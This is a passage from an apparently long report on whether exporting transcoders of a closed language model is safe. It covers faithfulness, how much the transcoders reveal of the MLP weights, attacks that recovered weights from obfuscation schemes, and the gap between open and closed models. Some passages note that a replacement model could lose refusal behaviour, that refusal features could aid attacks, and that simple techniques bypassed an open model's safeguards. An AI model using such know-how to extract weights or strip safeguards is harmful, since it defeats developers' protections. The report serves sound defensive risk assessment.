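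## Does the replacement compute answers the way the original does?

The replacement computes answers only roughly the way the original does. When researchers disturb a model and its replacement in the same way, the two react similarly one layer later and less similarly after that. Small constructed examples show that a transcoder can match the original on all its training data while using a different method.

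The replacement may compute answers differently from the original, because training only compares their outputs on the training text. For example, a model might add two-digit numbers by a general method, while its replacement stores a table of the sums in the training data. The two agree on every stored sum, but the replacement has no answer for a sum that isn't in the table. Sparsity doesn't guarantee the same computation either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two sparse autoencoders can share a decoder and meet the same limit on reconstruction error, yet use different features for the same input.

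For an export, this matters most for the model's rarer abilities. Suppose a specialist skill is needed on one token in 100,000, and the transcoders have a reconstruction error of 100% on those tokens. If their error everywhere else is 11.5%, the average rises to about 11.501%. Fixing the failure would barely lower the training loss, and nobody would notice the failure in a published average. A replacement that had learned the original's general method would probably handle many of the rare cases anyway.

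### A transcoder that memorises

Chris Olah of Anthropic built an example small enough to check by hand. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), the original layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two neurons per number do this exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −3, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 3, so the sum is 3. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the two-neuron solution without any help.

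Olah then replaced some of the training inputs with one fixed list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which he calls a datapoint feature. It adds

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

to the output. Here p · x is just the sum of the first three numbers. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it outputs p exactly. On other inputs it is active only if the first three numbers add up to more than 2, which rarely happens by chance.

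The sparsity penalty leads the transcoder to memorise the datapoint p with a single feature, which the original layer does not do. Handling p the way the original does takes three active features, one for each 1 in p, but this datapoint feature can do the same job alone. Olah found that memorisation depended on how often p appeared multiplied by how strongly training penalised active features. A datapoint feature emerged even when p made up only 5% of the data.

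The two methods can give different outputs on inputs close to p. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.8, the original changes only the first output. The datapoint feature's activation also drops from 1 to 0.8, which lowers all three outputs unless other features compensate.

Ordinary text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences and website boilerplate, so datapoint features could easily form if researchers don't remove duplicates. But language models also memorise passages, and in those cases a datapoint feature may accurately copy what the original model does. Olah removed the false datapoint feature by also training the transcoder to respond to small input changes as the original does. He describes his note as very preliminary.

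### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Georg Lange and colleagues argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) that a CLT can also diverge from the original because its features write directly to later layers. They can therefore bypass what the original computes in between.

They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand. It takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each of which is 1 or −1, and answers yes if *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer has four neurons:

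e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, then *e* is 1 and *f* is 0. When both pairs differ, the four values add up to 2 and *i* is 1, meaning yes. When only one pair differs, they add up to 1 and *i* is 0.

The CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs with the answer yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four activated on inputs in which a pair matched. A set of per-layer transcoders trained on the same data did learn a second-layer feature that reads the first layer's results, as the original model's neuron does.

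The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. It depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, which is only 2 (the square root of 4) for four vectors of length 1. Suppose a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of tanh(1), or 0.76. If it writes to three more layers, the penalty rises only to tanh(2), or 0.96. Three additional features would add 0.76 each. In a TopK CLT, which only limits the number of active features, the extra decoder vectors add no penalty.

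Lange and colleagues looked for signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 Small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the predicted token came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, every layer contributed a comparable amount.

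The researchers also compared the two kinds of transcoder on a line from the MIT software licence, where Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer set had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 prompts without them. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling". Suppressing them had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up, which Gemma couldn't have memorised. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its graph made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

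This favours the per-layer account, but nobody knows how Gemma computes the answer. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may really use a shallow lookup here, which would make the per-layer set the misleading one.

### Objections to the argument

When Lange and colleagues posted their work online, one reader objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and asked for inputs on which the toy network and its CLT disagree. Lange thought this was a good test, but replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than agreement on new inputs. For example, two programs can multiply any two numbers correctly even if one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication.

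Such inputs are easy to find for a simplified version of the lookup table. Suppose the feature for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) computes ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), and the features for the other three yes inputs follow the same pattern. This table gives the right answer on all 16 training inputs. But when *a* is 2, *b* is −1, and *c* and *d* are 1, the original computes *e* = 2 and therefore *i* = 1, but all four features in the table give 0.

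Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the whole function, and asked whether the missing step matters. Lange answered that the original uses two steps, so a one-step version can't be faithful, however well it reconstructs the outputs. The same reader suspected that the licence example showed only that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange replied that the sparsity loss encourages this kind of omission, and that more case studies would follow.

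The proposed fix is to penalise the decoder vector for each layer separately, so that features that write to more layers get a larger penalty. Someone who tried a version of this on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little difference in how active features were spread across layers, which is some evidence against the explanation. But the tanh function is so flat for strongly active features that even a much longer decoder would add almost nothing to their penalty, so the fix may have been too weak.

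### Copenhagen and Denmark

Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case of the same problem in a language model. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer transcoders show a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Models often need such chains because the residual stream tends to grow in magnitude from layer to layer, so information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it.

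The CLT replaces the whole chain with features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers. This makes the graph easier to read, and researchers can still trace the computation if a transcoder in the middle lacks a Copenhagen feature. But the CLT's graph omits an interaction found in the per-layer set, where the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other.

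Suppose someone weakens the Denmark signal halfway through the model. If the original has this feedback, its later Copenhagen signal weakens too. In the CLT, what the layer 1 features write to later layers is already fixed, so their Copenhagen signal stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues call the CLT unfaithful only to the extent that the original has the feedback, because the per-layer set is also an approximation.

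### Disturbing both models in the same way

Ameisen and colleagues measured mechanistic faithfulness more broadly by perturbing the residual stream at one token in both the original model and a local replacement model, with attention patterns frozen. They then compared how much each model's internal state changed at every later layer.

One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the original and the replacement had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4. A replacement that didn't react at all would have an error of 1. These figures are consistent with two changes of about the same size that point about 37 degrees apart. For example, if the original changes by (1, 0) and the replacement by (0.8, 0.6), both changes have a length of 1, their cosine similarity is 0.8, and the squared distance between them is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4.

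The discrepancies compounded over later layers. The predicted direction of the change became gradually less accurate, while its predicted size was sometimes far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size errors occur because the local replacement model doesn't recompute its normalisation after the disturbance. An ordinary replacement model does recompute it, so these errors might not affect an exported set. But an exported set would lack the error terms that made the two models match before the disturbance.

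Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test, even though their top prediction matches the original model's more often. Higher top-1 agreement therefore doesn't mean that a replacement is more faithful.

Per-layer transcoders got the direction right about as well as CLTs. Their error was lower one layer after the disturbance, but in the largest sets it grew slightly faster from there. Per-layer transcoders did not clearly outperform CLTs, as they should have if skipping steps made CLTs much less accurate.

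Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well attribution graphs predict the effects of individual features. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and recorded how much later features changed in the original model. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so this result shows that the graphs are fairly good at identifying which effects are large, but not that they predict the sizes accurately.

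Some agreement in experiments like this is nearly automatic. With attention frozen, the vectors the researchers add or remove determine a feature's direct effect on a later feature, so only the indirect effects are a real test. The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their usual activation to change the model's answer, because setting them to zero had too little effect. This suggests that the features probably capture only part of the mechanism.

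### Models with known mechanisms

Researchers could judge a transcoder more easily if they knew what it should find. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a five-layer model on children's stories for this purpose. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight are active at a time, and most of the neurons examined respond to a single recognisable concept.

They then trained a transcoder on the middle layer, also with 8,192 features and eight active, so it could have copied the layer exactly. Its reconstruction error was only 1%, but its closest match to each neuron's output vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.71. A sparse autoencoder reached 0.47, and by a rough calculation the closest of 8,192 random vectors would reach about 0.24. The transcoder found much of the layer's real structure, but its individual parts still differed noticeably from the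 layer's, even though it reproduced the layer's output almost perfectly.

One possible reason is that rarely active neurons match poorly. The average similarity gives every neuron equal weight, whereas reconstruction error depends mostly on the neurons that are active often. If so, transcoders copy common computations well but rare ones badly.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

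GPT-2 Small is a real model with a partly known mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it has to continue with a later year, and earlier research identified neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT on the model to test whether it would recover this mechanism. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports several features that promote larger numbers, but some are very narrow. One affects the prediction only when the starting year is between 1706 and 1714, and another only when it is 1711.

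A general rule covers both 1711 and 1763, but a collection of special cases covers 1763 only if the CLT has learned a feature for it. The evidence is limited because Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, and the feature for 1711 is also active before small numbers in many other kinds of text.

Researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues point out that transcoders instead show lookup features for particular combinations of inputs, and say that transcoders can "shatter" the original model's geometry. Ameisen and colleagues think the helix account may be incomplete, because it can't describe some important features, such as the one that promotes numbers starting with 95. A lookup table can also be quite general, since a table of the 100 possible pairs of final digits gives the last digit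 of the sum of any two whole numbers.

### The case for trusting transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues train the CLT on a broad range of text and require it to match the original's activations at every layer, not just its final output. They hope this limits the problem.

Olah explains the second point with sorting algorithms. Many different algorithms can sort a list, but if two of them must have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Similarly, a set of per-layer transcoders can't replace doubling and then tripling with multiplying by six, because the first transcoder has to output the doubled number.

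This argument is much weaker for CLTs. In the network that Lange and colleagues built, the CLT matched the original's output after both layers but skipped a step, because its first-layer features produced both outputs. A per-layer transcoder has to compute each layer's output from that layer's own input. Its computation can still differ from the original's within a layer, as the absolute-value example shows. When Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how transcoders and MLPs react to small input changes, most of the agreement came from features that match single neurons.

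Matching each layer also doesn't guarantee that the transcoders will work well with the rest of the model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* tested transcoders without a "bridging" loss, which helps their outputs fit in with later layers. Reconstruction error stayed very low, but KL divergence rose, especially when transcoders replaced the last several layers.

Broad data should help most with common concepts. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model was trained on about 3 billion tokens, so a concept that comes up once in 100 million tokens would have appeared about 30 times. It would have appeared about 160 times in the training data for Haiku's largest CLT. Those are few examples for learning a good feature, particularly when the CLT has to represent millions of other concepts with the same capacity.

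### Rare and unusual inputs

Haiku refused the scrambled request for password-stealing software, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what activated those features, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They don't find this surprising, since the prompt is so unlike typical training text.

A replacement model running without error terms would lose the information those terms carried. It might fail to interpret the request at all, or it might keep enough information to start writing the software but not enough to refuse. An exported set of transcoders might therefore lose the original model's safety behaviour, even where it keeps the original's abilities.

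New combinations of familiar concepts could also be a problem. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), sparse autoencoders trained without certain combinations of features failed on those combinations. Transcoders might fail the same way on specialist tasks, which often combine ordinary concepts in ways that seldom appear in training text. But rarity can't explain every failure. Lange says CLTs also fail on sequences the model has memorised, which should be the simplest of all, and that his team can't yet explain why.

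These results suggest that specialist ability would suffer more than everyday fluency, but they don't show that any particular dangerous or valuable skill would disappear. The malware prompt is a single example, and it is unusual mainly because of its spelling. A virology question in plain English might activate features that the transcoders have learned well. A large error node shows only that the transcoders missed something, and the replacement might still get the answer right.

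How closely the replacement's answers match the original's depends heavily on the data used to train the transcoders. Researchers studying what a model knows about biological weapons would probably train on plenty of text about that subject, and their transcoders could then preserve the ability the developer most wants to protect, even if the average reconstruction error were high. The developer should therefore ask what the training data contained and test the replacement on specialist questions as well as ordinary ones.

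## How much of the original MLP weights can be read off a transcoder?

Many transcoder features are rough copies of individual neurons in the original MLP, so an exported set of features reveals a lot about the original weights. The copies are too inaccurate and incomplete to use directly as weights, and nobody appears to have published an attempt to refine them into a working MLP.

Most of the evidence comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who compared open transcoders with the MLP layers they imitate. They had the original weights and didn't try to recover them from a transcoder alone, so their results measure how closely transcoders resemble those layers. Any conclusion about what an outsider could extract from a transcoder is an inference.

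### What counts as a neuron feature

The two vectors with which a neuron in a gated MLP reads its input are called gate and up. The neuron's activation is

a = σ(gate · x) × (up · x)

where σ is a function that leaves large positive scores almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. When the neuron is strongly active, *a* is roughly the product of the two scores. Suppose gate is (1, 0) and up is (0, 1). The input (3, 3) then gives about 9, the input (3, −3) gives about −9, and the input (3, 0) gives 0. The neuron responds most strongly to two directions, gate + up and gate − up, and it writes its output vector in the first case and the reverse of that vector in the second.

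Shabalin and Piotrowski count a transcoder feature as a neuron feature if its encoder is close to one of these two directions and its decoder is close to the same neuron's output vector. "Close" means a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, which is far closer than chance would produce in a space of 2,560 dimensions. By a rough calculation, the closest of 10,000 random vectors would reach a similarity of only about 0.08.

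Neuron features also behave like their matching neurons. Given one token where a typical neuron feature is active and one where it isn't, the matching neuron's activation distinguishes them about 98% of the time. However, the feature is active only about a third as often as its neuron.

### How common neuron features are

All 13 open transcoder sets in the study contain neuron features. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. Every transcoder has 262,144 features.

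| Model | Neurons in the layer | Neuron features as a share of all features | Neuron features as a share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The last column is so much higher because neuron features are active more than ten times as often as the others, on average.

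Shabalin and Piotrowski say the share of neuron features rises with model size because larger models have more neurons while the number of features stays fixed. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share rises sixfold from the smallest model to the largest while the number of neurons only triples. Part of the rise seems to come from multiple features copying the same neuron. The 27B transcoder has about 97,000 neuron features in this layer, or 4.5 per neuron, compared with 2.2 per neuron in the 1B model. A developer therefore can't treat the 37.1% as the fraction of the layer's weights that would leak.

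The figures also depend on the threshold and the layer. At a threshold of 0.7, neuron features average 17.7% of the 27B model's features in the later half of its layers and 3.9% in the earlier half. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rises from almost nothing in the first layers to over half by the middle layers. One possible reason is that neurons in early layers respond to more unrelated concepts, which would make them less useful to a transcoder that can use only a few features at a time.

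### How many neurons have a match

For an export decision, the share of original neurons that have a close match among the transcoder's features is more informative than the share of features that match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B by training transcoders of five sizes, each with 64 features active per token, and comparing only the output vectors.

| Features in the transcoder | Neurons matched at 0.7 or above | Neurons matched at 0.9 or above |
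|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 78% | 56% |
| 65,000 | 87% | 72% |
| 128,000 | 90% | 78% |
| 256,000 | 93% | 86% |
| 1 million | 93% | 85% |

Even the smallest transcoder, with about three features per neuron, contains approximate output vectors for most of the layer's neurons. Increasing the number of features adds matches only up to 256,000 features. These figures describe one fairly late layer, and the share of neurons whose input vectors also match is probably lower.

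This copying also happens without a transcoder. The same study trained an ordinary gated MLP to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B from its inputs and outputs. When the student had as many neurons as the original, it reproduced 72.6% of the original neurons at a threshold of 0.7 and 52.2% at 0.9. With half as many neurons it reproduced 28.2%, and with an eighth as many it reproduced 0.9%. The incomplete recovery at equal size fits the finding in *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) that standard training usually can't recover all of a teacher's parameters with a student of the same size.

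Anyone with enough recorded inputs and outputs from a layer could train such a student without a transcoder. This is another reason to keep recorded activations inside the secure environment.

### What the other features contain

Many of the remaining features seem to contain little information about the original MLP, so much of an exported file could be left over from random initialization. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained their 32,000-feature transcoder, 9,800 features reappeared, of which about 7,600 were neuron features. In a million-feature transcoder, only 22,000 reappeared, close to the 20,480 directions that the layer's neurons respond to. In a 262,000-feature transcoder, the encoders of neuron features ended up unrelated to their random starting values, but the typical encoder of the other features still had a cosine similarity of 0.48 with its starting value.

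Another test compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For a layer that computes (2x₁, x₁ + x₂), the rows are (2, 0) and (1, 1). The two Jacobians matched only loosely, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached about the same figure, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

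An open transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B contains recognisable parts of the model's machinery for addition. Earlier researchers had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer, and switching them off cuts the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the transcoder for features that write in the same directions as these neurons and found 87. Removing what those features contribute cut accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely match individual neurons cut it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

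The other features are not all noise, and a feature can carry information about the weights without matching any one neuron. In transcoders with JumpReLU features, about 67,000 features reappeared after retraining. At most 13,000 of these were neuron features, and nobody has explained the rest. Transcoders also learn features for specific word pairs, such as "social security", that hardly any single neuron in a dense model represents. Some features combine several neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, one feature responds specifically to the word "red". The closest neuron's output vector has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the feature's decoder, and a weighted mixture of four neurons reaches 0.85.

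An outsider with only the transcoder wouldn't know which features are copies of MLP neurons. Knowing which features are active most often would help, and so would a second training run. In the TopK transcoders, 48% to 78% of the features that reappeared in a second run were neuron features, depending on size. Researchers have good scientific reasons to export several runs, but each additional run would make the copied neurons easier to identify.

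### Cross-layer transcoders and mixtures of experts

CLTs also contain neuron features. At a threshold of 0.6, these make up 28.7% of the features in an open CLT for Gemma 2 2B and 13.0% in one for Llama 3.2 1B, measured at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model.

Within both CLTs, the more a feature writes to later layers, the less its encoder resembles any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers don't reflect how the original model works, which is consistent with the toy network in which a CLT skipped a step. It also suggests that, in an export, the features that distinguish a CLT from a set of per-layer transcoders reveal the least about individual neurons. However, two small CLTs are too few to rely on.

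The results for mixture-of-experts models are more reassuring. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with 262,144 features, about two per neuron, on one layer of Qwen 3.5 35B, but only 25.6% of the neurons had a match. The layer has too many neurons for a transcoder of ordinary size to copy. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend at least four features per neuron, which would take more than 500,000 features in this layer, and say that in practice this rules out transcoders for such models.

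If a closed model is a mixture of experts, a typical set of transcoders would probably reveal a minority of its neurons. Neurons that are active more often are more likely to have a match, so this minority wouldn't be random. The evidence comes from one layer of one model.

### Training choices that disclose more

Ordinary transcoder training doesn't use the original weights, but some newer methods do. Neuron initialisation starts each encoder row as a copy of a direction that a neuron responds to, with 10% random noise added. This speeds up training and leaves fewer features permanently inactive. In a transcoder with 256,000 features, the share of encoder rows with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. In the mixture-of-experts layer, the share of neurons with a match rose from 25.6% to 44.0%.

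Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that other researchers consider this method, so a developer could well be asked to export transcoders trained this way. The developer can prevent this by giving researchers access to activations but not weights.

A substitute built from the original MLP's most active neurons beat transcoders on KL divergence in Gemma 3 4B and the other models tested. But its neurons use the original weights, so exporting it would mean exporting the MLP, which the developer wants to keep private.

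### Why rough copies aren't usable weights

Someone who wanted to rebuild the MLP from neuron features would face several problems, starting with accuracy. If a copied vector has cosine similarity *c* with the original, then even after scaling it to the best possible length, the error that remains is

√(1 − c²)

as a fraction of the original vector's length. A similarity of 0.7 leaves an error of 71%, and a similarity of 0.9 leaves 44%. Getting within 1% takes a similarity of 0.99995.

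The right scale is also unknown, because the lengths of a feature's vectors don't translate directly into the lengths of the neuron's. A feature's activation rises linearly once it passes its threshold, but a strongly active neuron's rises roughly with the square of the input. In the earlier example, doubling the input from (3, 3) to (6, 6) raises the neuron's activation from 9 to 36.

A feature that matches gate + up shows only the sum of the two vectors, and different pairs can have the same sum. For example, (1, 1) could be (1, 0) plus (0, 1) or (0.8, 0.3) plus (0.2, 0.7). Many neurons also have a feature that matches the difference between gate and up, and the sum and difference together constrain the two vectors much more tightly. But both are approximate and have unknown lengths, so any errors carry over into the estimates of gate and up.

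About 7% of neurons have no match in the best case for Gemma 3 4B, and about three-quarters have none in the mixture-of-experts layer. Matches are scarcest in the early layers, where errors tend to do the most damage. Shabalin and Piotrowski also had to correct for Gemma 3's normalisation weights to line up features with neurons, and an exported set doesn't include those weights.

An outsider could train the rough copies further, but training them to imitate the transcoder would reproduce the transcoder's errors. Training them inside the whole model would require the attention layers, which the outsider also lacks.

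Further training can sometimes make up for missing information about a model's weights, as research on protecting models that run on customers' own devices shows. In these protection schemes, a small secure chip scrambles the weights, sends them to an ordinary processor for the heavy arithmetic, and then corrects the results. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that seven such schemes are versions of one general form, which leaves the directions of the weight vectors largely exposed. Given those directions but not the vectors' scale, they could build a model about as accurate as the original by fine-tuning on less than 1% as much data as its owner had used.

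The comparison with transcoders is loose, because those directions were nearly exact and the protected models were fine-tuned versions of public ones. An attacker who starts from the public version already has a good approximation of every neuron. These results therefore matter more to a developer whose closed model descends from an open one than to one who trained from scratch.

A related attack shows that it is possible to identify neurons without recovering their weights. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke a scheme called ArrowCloak, which was meant to hide directions as well. Their rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. They then attacked a much stronger version of the scheme on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They could still match 99.98% of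 the scrambled vectors to the original ones, but the rebuilt classifier agreed with the original only 48% of the time, no better than chance. Neuron features might similarly let an outsider recognise neurons without being able to rebuild a working model.

### TaylorMLP, a scheme that was meant to hide the weights

TaylorMLP was designed to conceal weights and failed, so transformed weights may be unsafe to release even if nobody has yet reversed the transformation. The same applies to transcoders, which were never designed to conceal anything.

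*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) describes TaylorMLP, a method meant to let developers release a model that people can run but not take over. It replaces the nonlinear function in each MLP layer with a Taylor series, which approximates a curve near a chosen point by adding up powers of the distance from that point, each multiplied by a coefficient. Near zero, for example, eˣ is about 1 + x + x²/2. TaylorMLP blends the layer's output matrix into the coefficients, and users receive these instead of the matrix, along with the rest of the model.

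With enough terms, the released version of Mistral 7B performs nearly as well as the original, averaging 46.0% on four tests compared with 46.1%. Released models run about four to nine times slower than the originals, depending on the model. The researchers intended this slowdown to deter large-scale misuse.

They described recovering the original weights as infeasible and supported this with two experiments in which they replaced the hidden weights with random numbers and tried to relearn them. After fine-tuning on the test datasets, Mistral averaged 7.8%. Llama 3 8B, trained to match the original's output probabilities, reached a perplexity of 257, compared with 12.7 for the original. But neither experiment used the published coefficients, which an attacker would have.

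In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the published numbers to recover the hidden weights. This is possible because each hidden weight affects several of the published numbers, which together contain enough information to calculate it. In six models with up to 13 billion parameters, they recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the hidden weights to within 1%. The largest model took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer without a GPU, at an estimated cost of 22 cents.

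This attack wouldn't work on a transcoder. It reverses the exact formula that computes TaylorMLP's coefficients from the weights, whereas a transcoder is trained on activations, which loses information and adds random variation. That is an advantage, but it doesn't prove that a transcoder is safe, and the experiments on TaylorMLP show how easily a developer can test the wrong attack.

### Applying formal definitions of security

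Yang and colleagues argue that schemes for releasing weights need precise definitions of security, like those in cryptography. They state each definition as a game, and in most of the games an attacker receives the released files. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage. None of the definitions was written for transcoders, but they help separate questions that a developer might otherwise confuse.

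Correctness means that the released version gives the same outputs as the original, within a small tolerance. TaylorMLP nearly meets this standard. A transcoder set doesn't, since a full replacement agreed with its original on only about half of moderately hard prompts, and the set can't run without the missing parts. These shortcomings help protect the developer.

Security against weight recovery means that no attacker can produce the original weights, within a small tolerance, from the released files. TaylorMLP fails this test. Nobody knows whether transcoders pass it, because nobody has published a serious recovery attempt or a proof. Yang and colleagues call this a relatively weak requirement. A set of transcoders could meet it and still disclose the approximate direction of nine in ten neurons.

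Indistinguishability is a much stricter requirement. The attacker receives the original weights of two models trained on the same data, plus the released version of one of them, and has to identify which model the release came from. If nobody can do better than guessing, nobody can recover the weights, because anyone who recovered them could compare them with the two originals.

Transcoders would almost certainly fail this test. The attacker could count neuron features, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did, and find thousands of matches with one model and hardly any with the other. Or the attacker could run both models and check which one's MLP outputs the transcoders reconstruct. Any transcoder set that is useful for research has to fit one particular model, so a developer who insisted on indistinguishability would never export anything useful. Failing the test doesn't imply that anyone could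 recover the weights.

A workable standard would lie between these two definitions, such as a limit on how many neurons an attacker can recover to a given accuracy. The developer can measure part of this before an export because it has the original weights. It can find the closest feature to each neuron and count how many of these matches have a similarity above 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. A high count at 0.99 would be a clear reason to refuse the export. A low count would be weaker evidence for allowing it, because an attacker could estimate a neuron by combining several features, which a search for single matches wouldn't detect.

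## What decides whether a full set is safe to export?

Whether a full set is safe to export depends mainly on how far the closed model is ahead of models that anyone can download, and on what else is exported with the transcoders. If outsiders can already get a better model for free, a degraded copy of the closed one gives them little. The size of the file is a poor guide to whether exporting it is safe.

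### What anyone can already download

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model first reached each major open model's score on a broad index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so an unreleased model's lead could be longer.

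The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity than across abilities in general. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For abilities in general, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for the first part of 2026. A reviewer should therefore use the gap for whichever ability the developer is worried about.

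Open models can already do some dangerous things. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 can build complete software attacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received them, for roughly $1,000 each.

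### The break-even point

Suppose the closed model is *G* months ahead of the best open one, and a copy built from the transcoders is as good as a closed model from *D* months earlier. The copy gives outsiders something new only if *D* is less than *G*, and the advantage lasts about *G* − *D* months, because the copy stays the same while open models improve. If the closed model's lead is 6.5 months, a copy three months behind the original gives outsiders a 3.5-month advantage, and a copy eight months behind gives them none.

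The relationship between loss and training compute gives a rough idea of how good a copy has to be. If bigger budgets and better methods together multiply effective training compute by ten each year, a lead of *G* months corresponds to a factor of 10^(G/12) in compute. With the exponent of −0.05 used earlier, the copy breaks even when its loss is 10^(0.05G/12) times the original's.

| Lead over open models | Share of the original's compute the copy must be worth | Largest loss increase at which it breaks even |
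|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% | 2.9% |
| 6.5 months | 29% | 6.4% |
| 12 months | 10% | 12.2% |

The earlier rough estimate for Pythia 160M was a loss increase of about 16% with every MLP layer replaced, which would outweigh a three-month lead several times over. Larger sets on larger models might do better. The tenfold growth is also only an assumption, and average loss on text doesn't measure much of what recent training has added, such as skill at long reasoning.

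A developer can avoid the conversion by running the replacement and the best open model on the same benchmarks. This comparison favours the replacement, because it runs with the original model's attention, embeddings and output matrix, which the recipient of an export wouldn't have. If the replacement still scores clearly lower, outsiders probably couldn't use the transcoders to get ahead of open models without doing a lot of training of their own.

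Even a short lead can be worth protecting. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it knew of that could build sophisticated attacks by itself, it gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the roughly five months before similarly capable models became widely available. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that nobody could restrict such abilities to well-meaning users any longer. That may be right over a year or two, but restricting access was still useful for those five months.

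The break-even test also leaves out harms that don't depend on how good the copy is. A set that predicts text badly could still help someone attack the original, for instance by showing which features are involved in refusing a request. It would also reveal the model's width and number of layers, which some developers keep secret.

### Copying a model through its interface

Distillation, which means training another model on a closed model's answers, is a more direct way to make a cheap imitation of that model than using transcoders. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but it also works on a competitor's.

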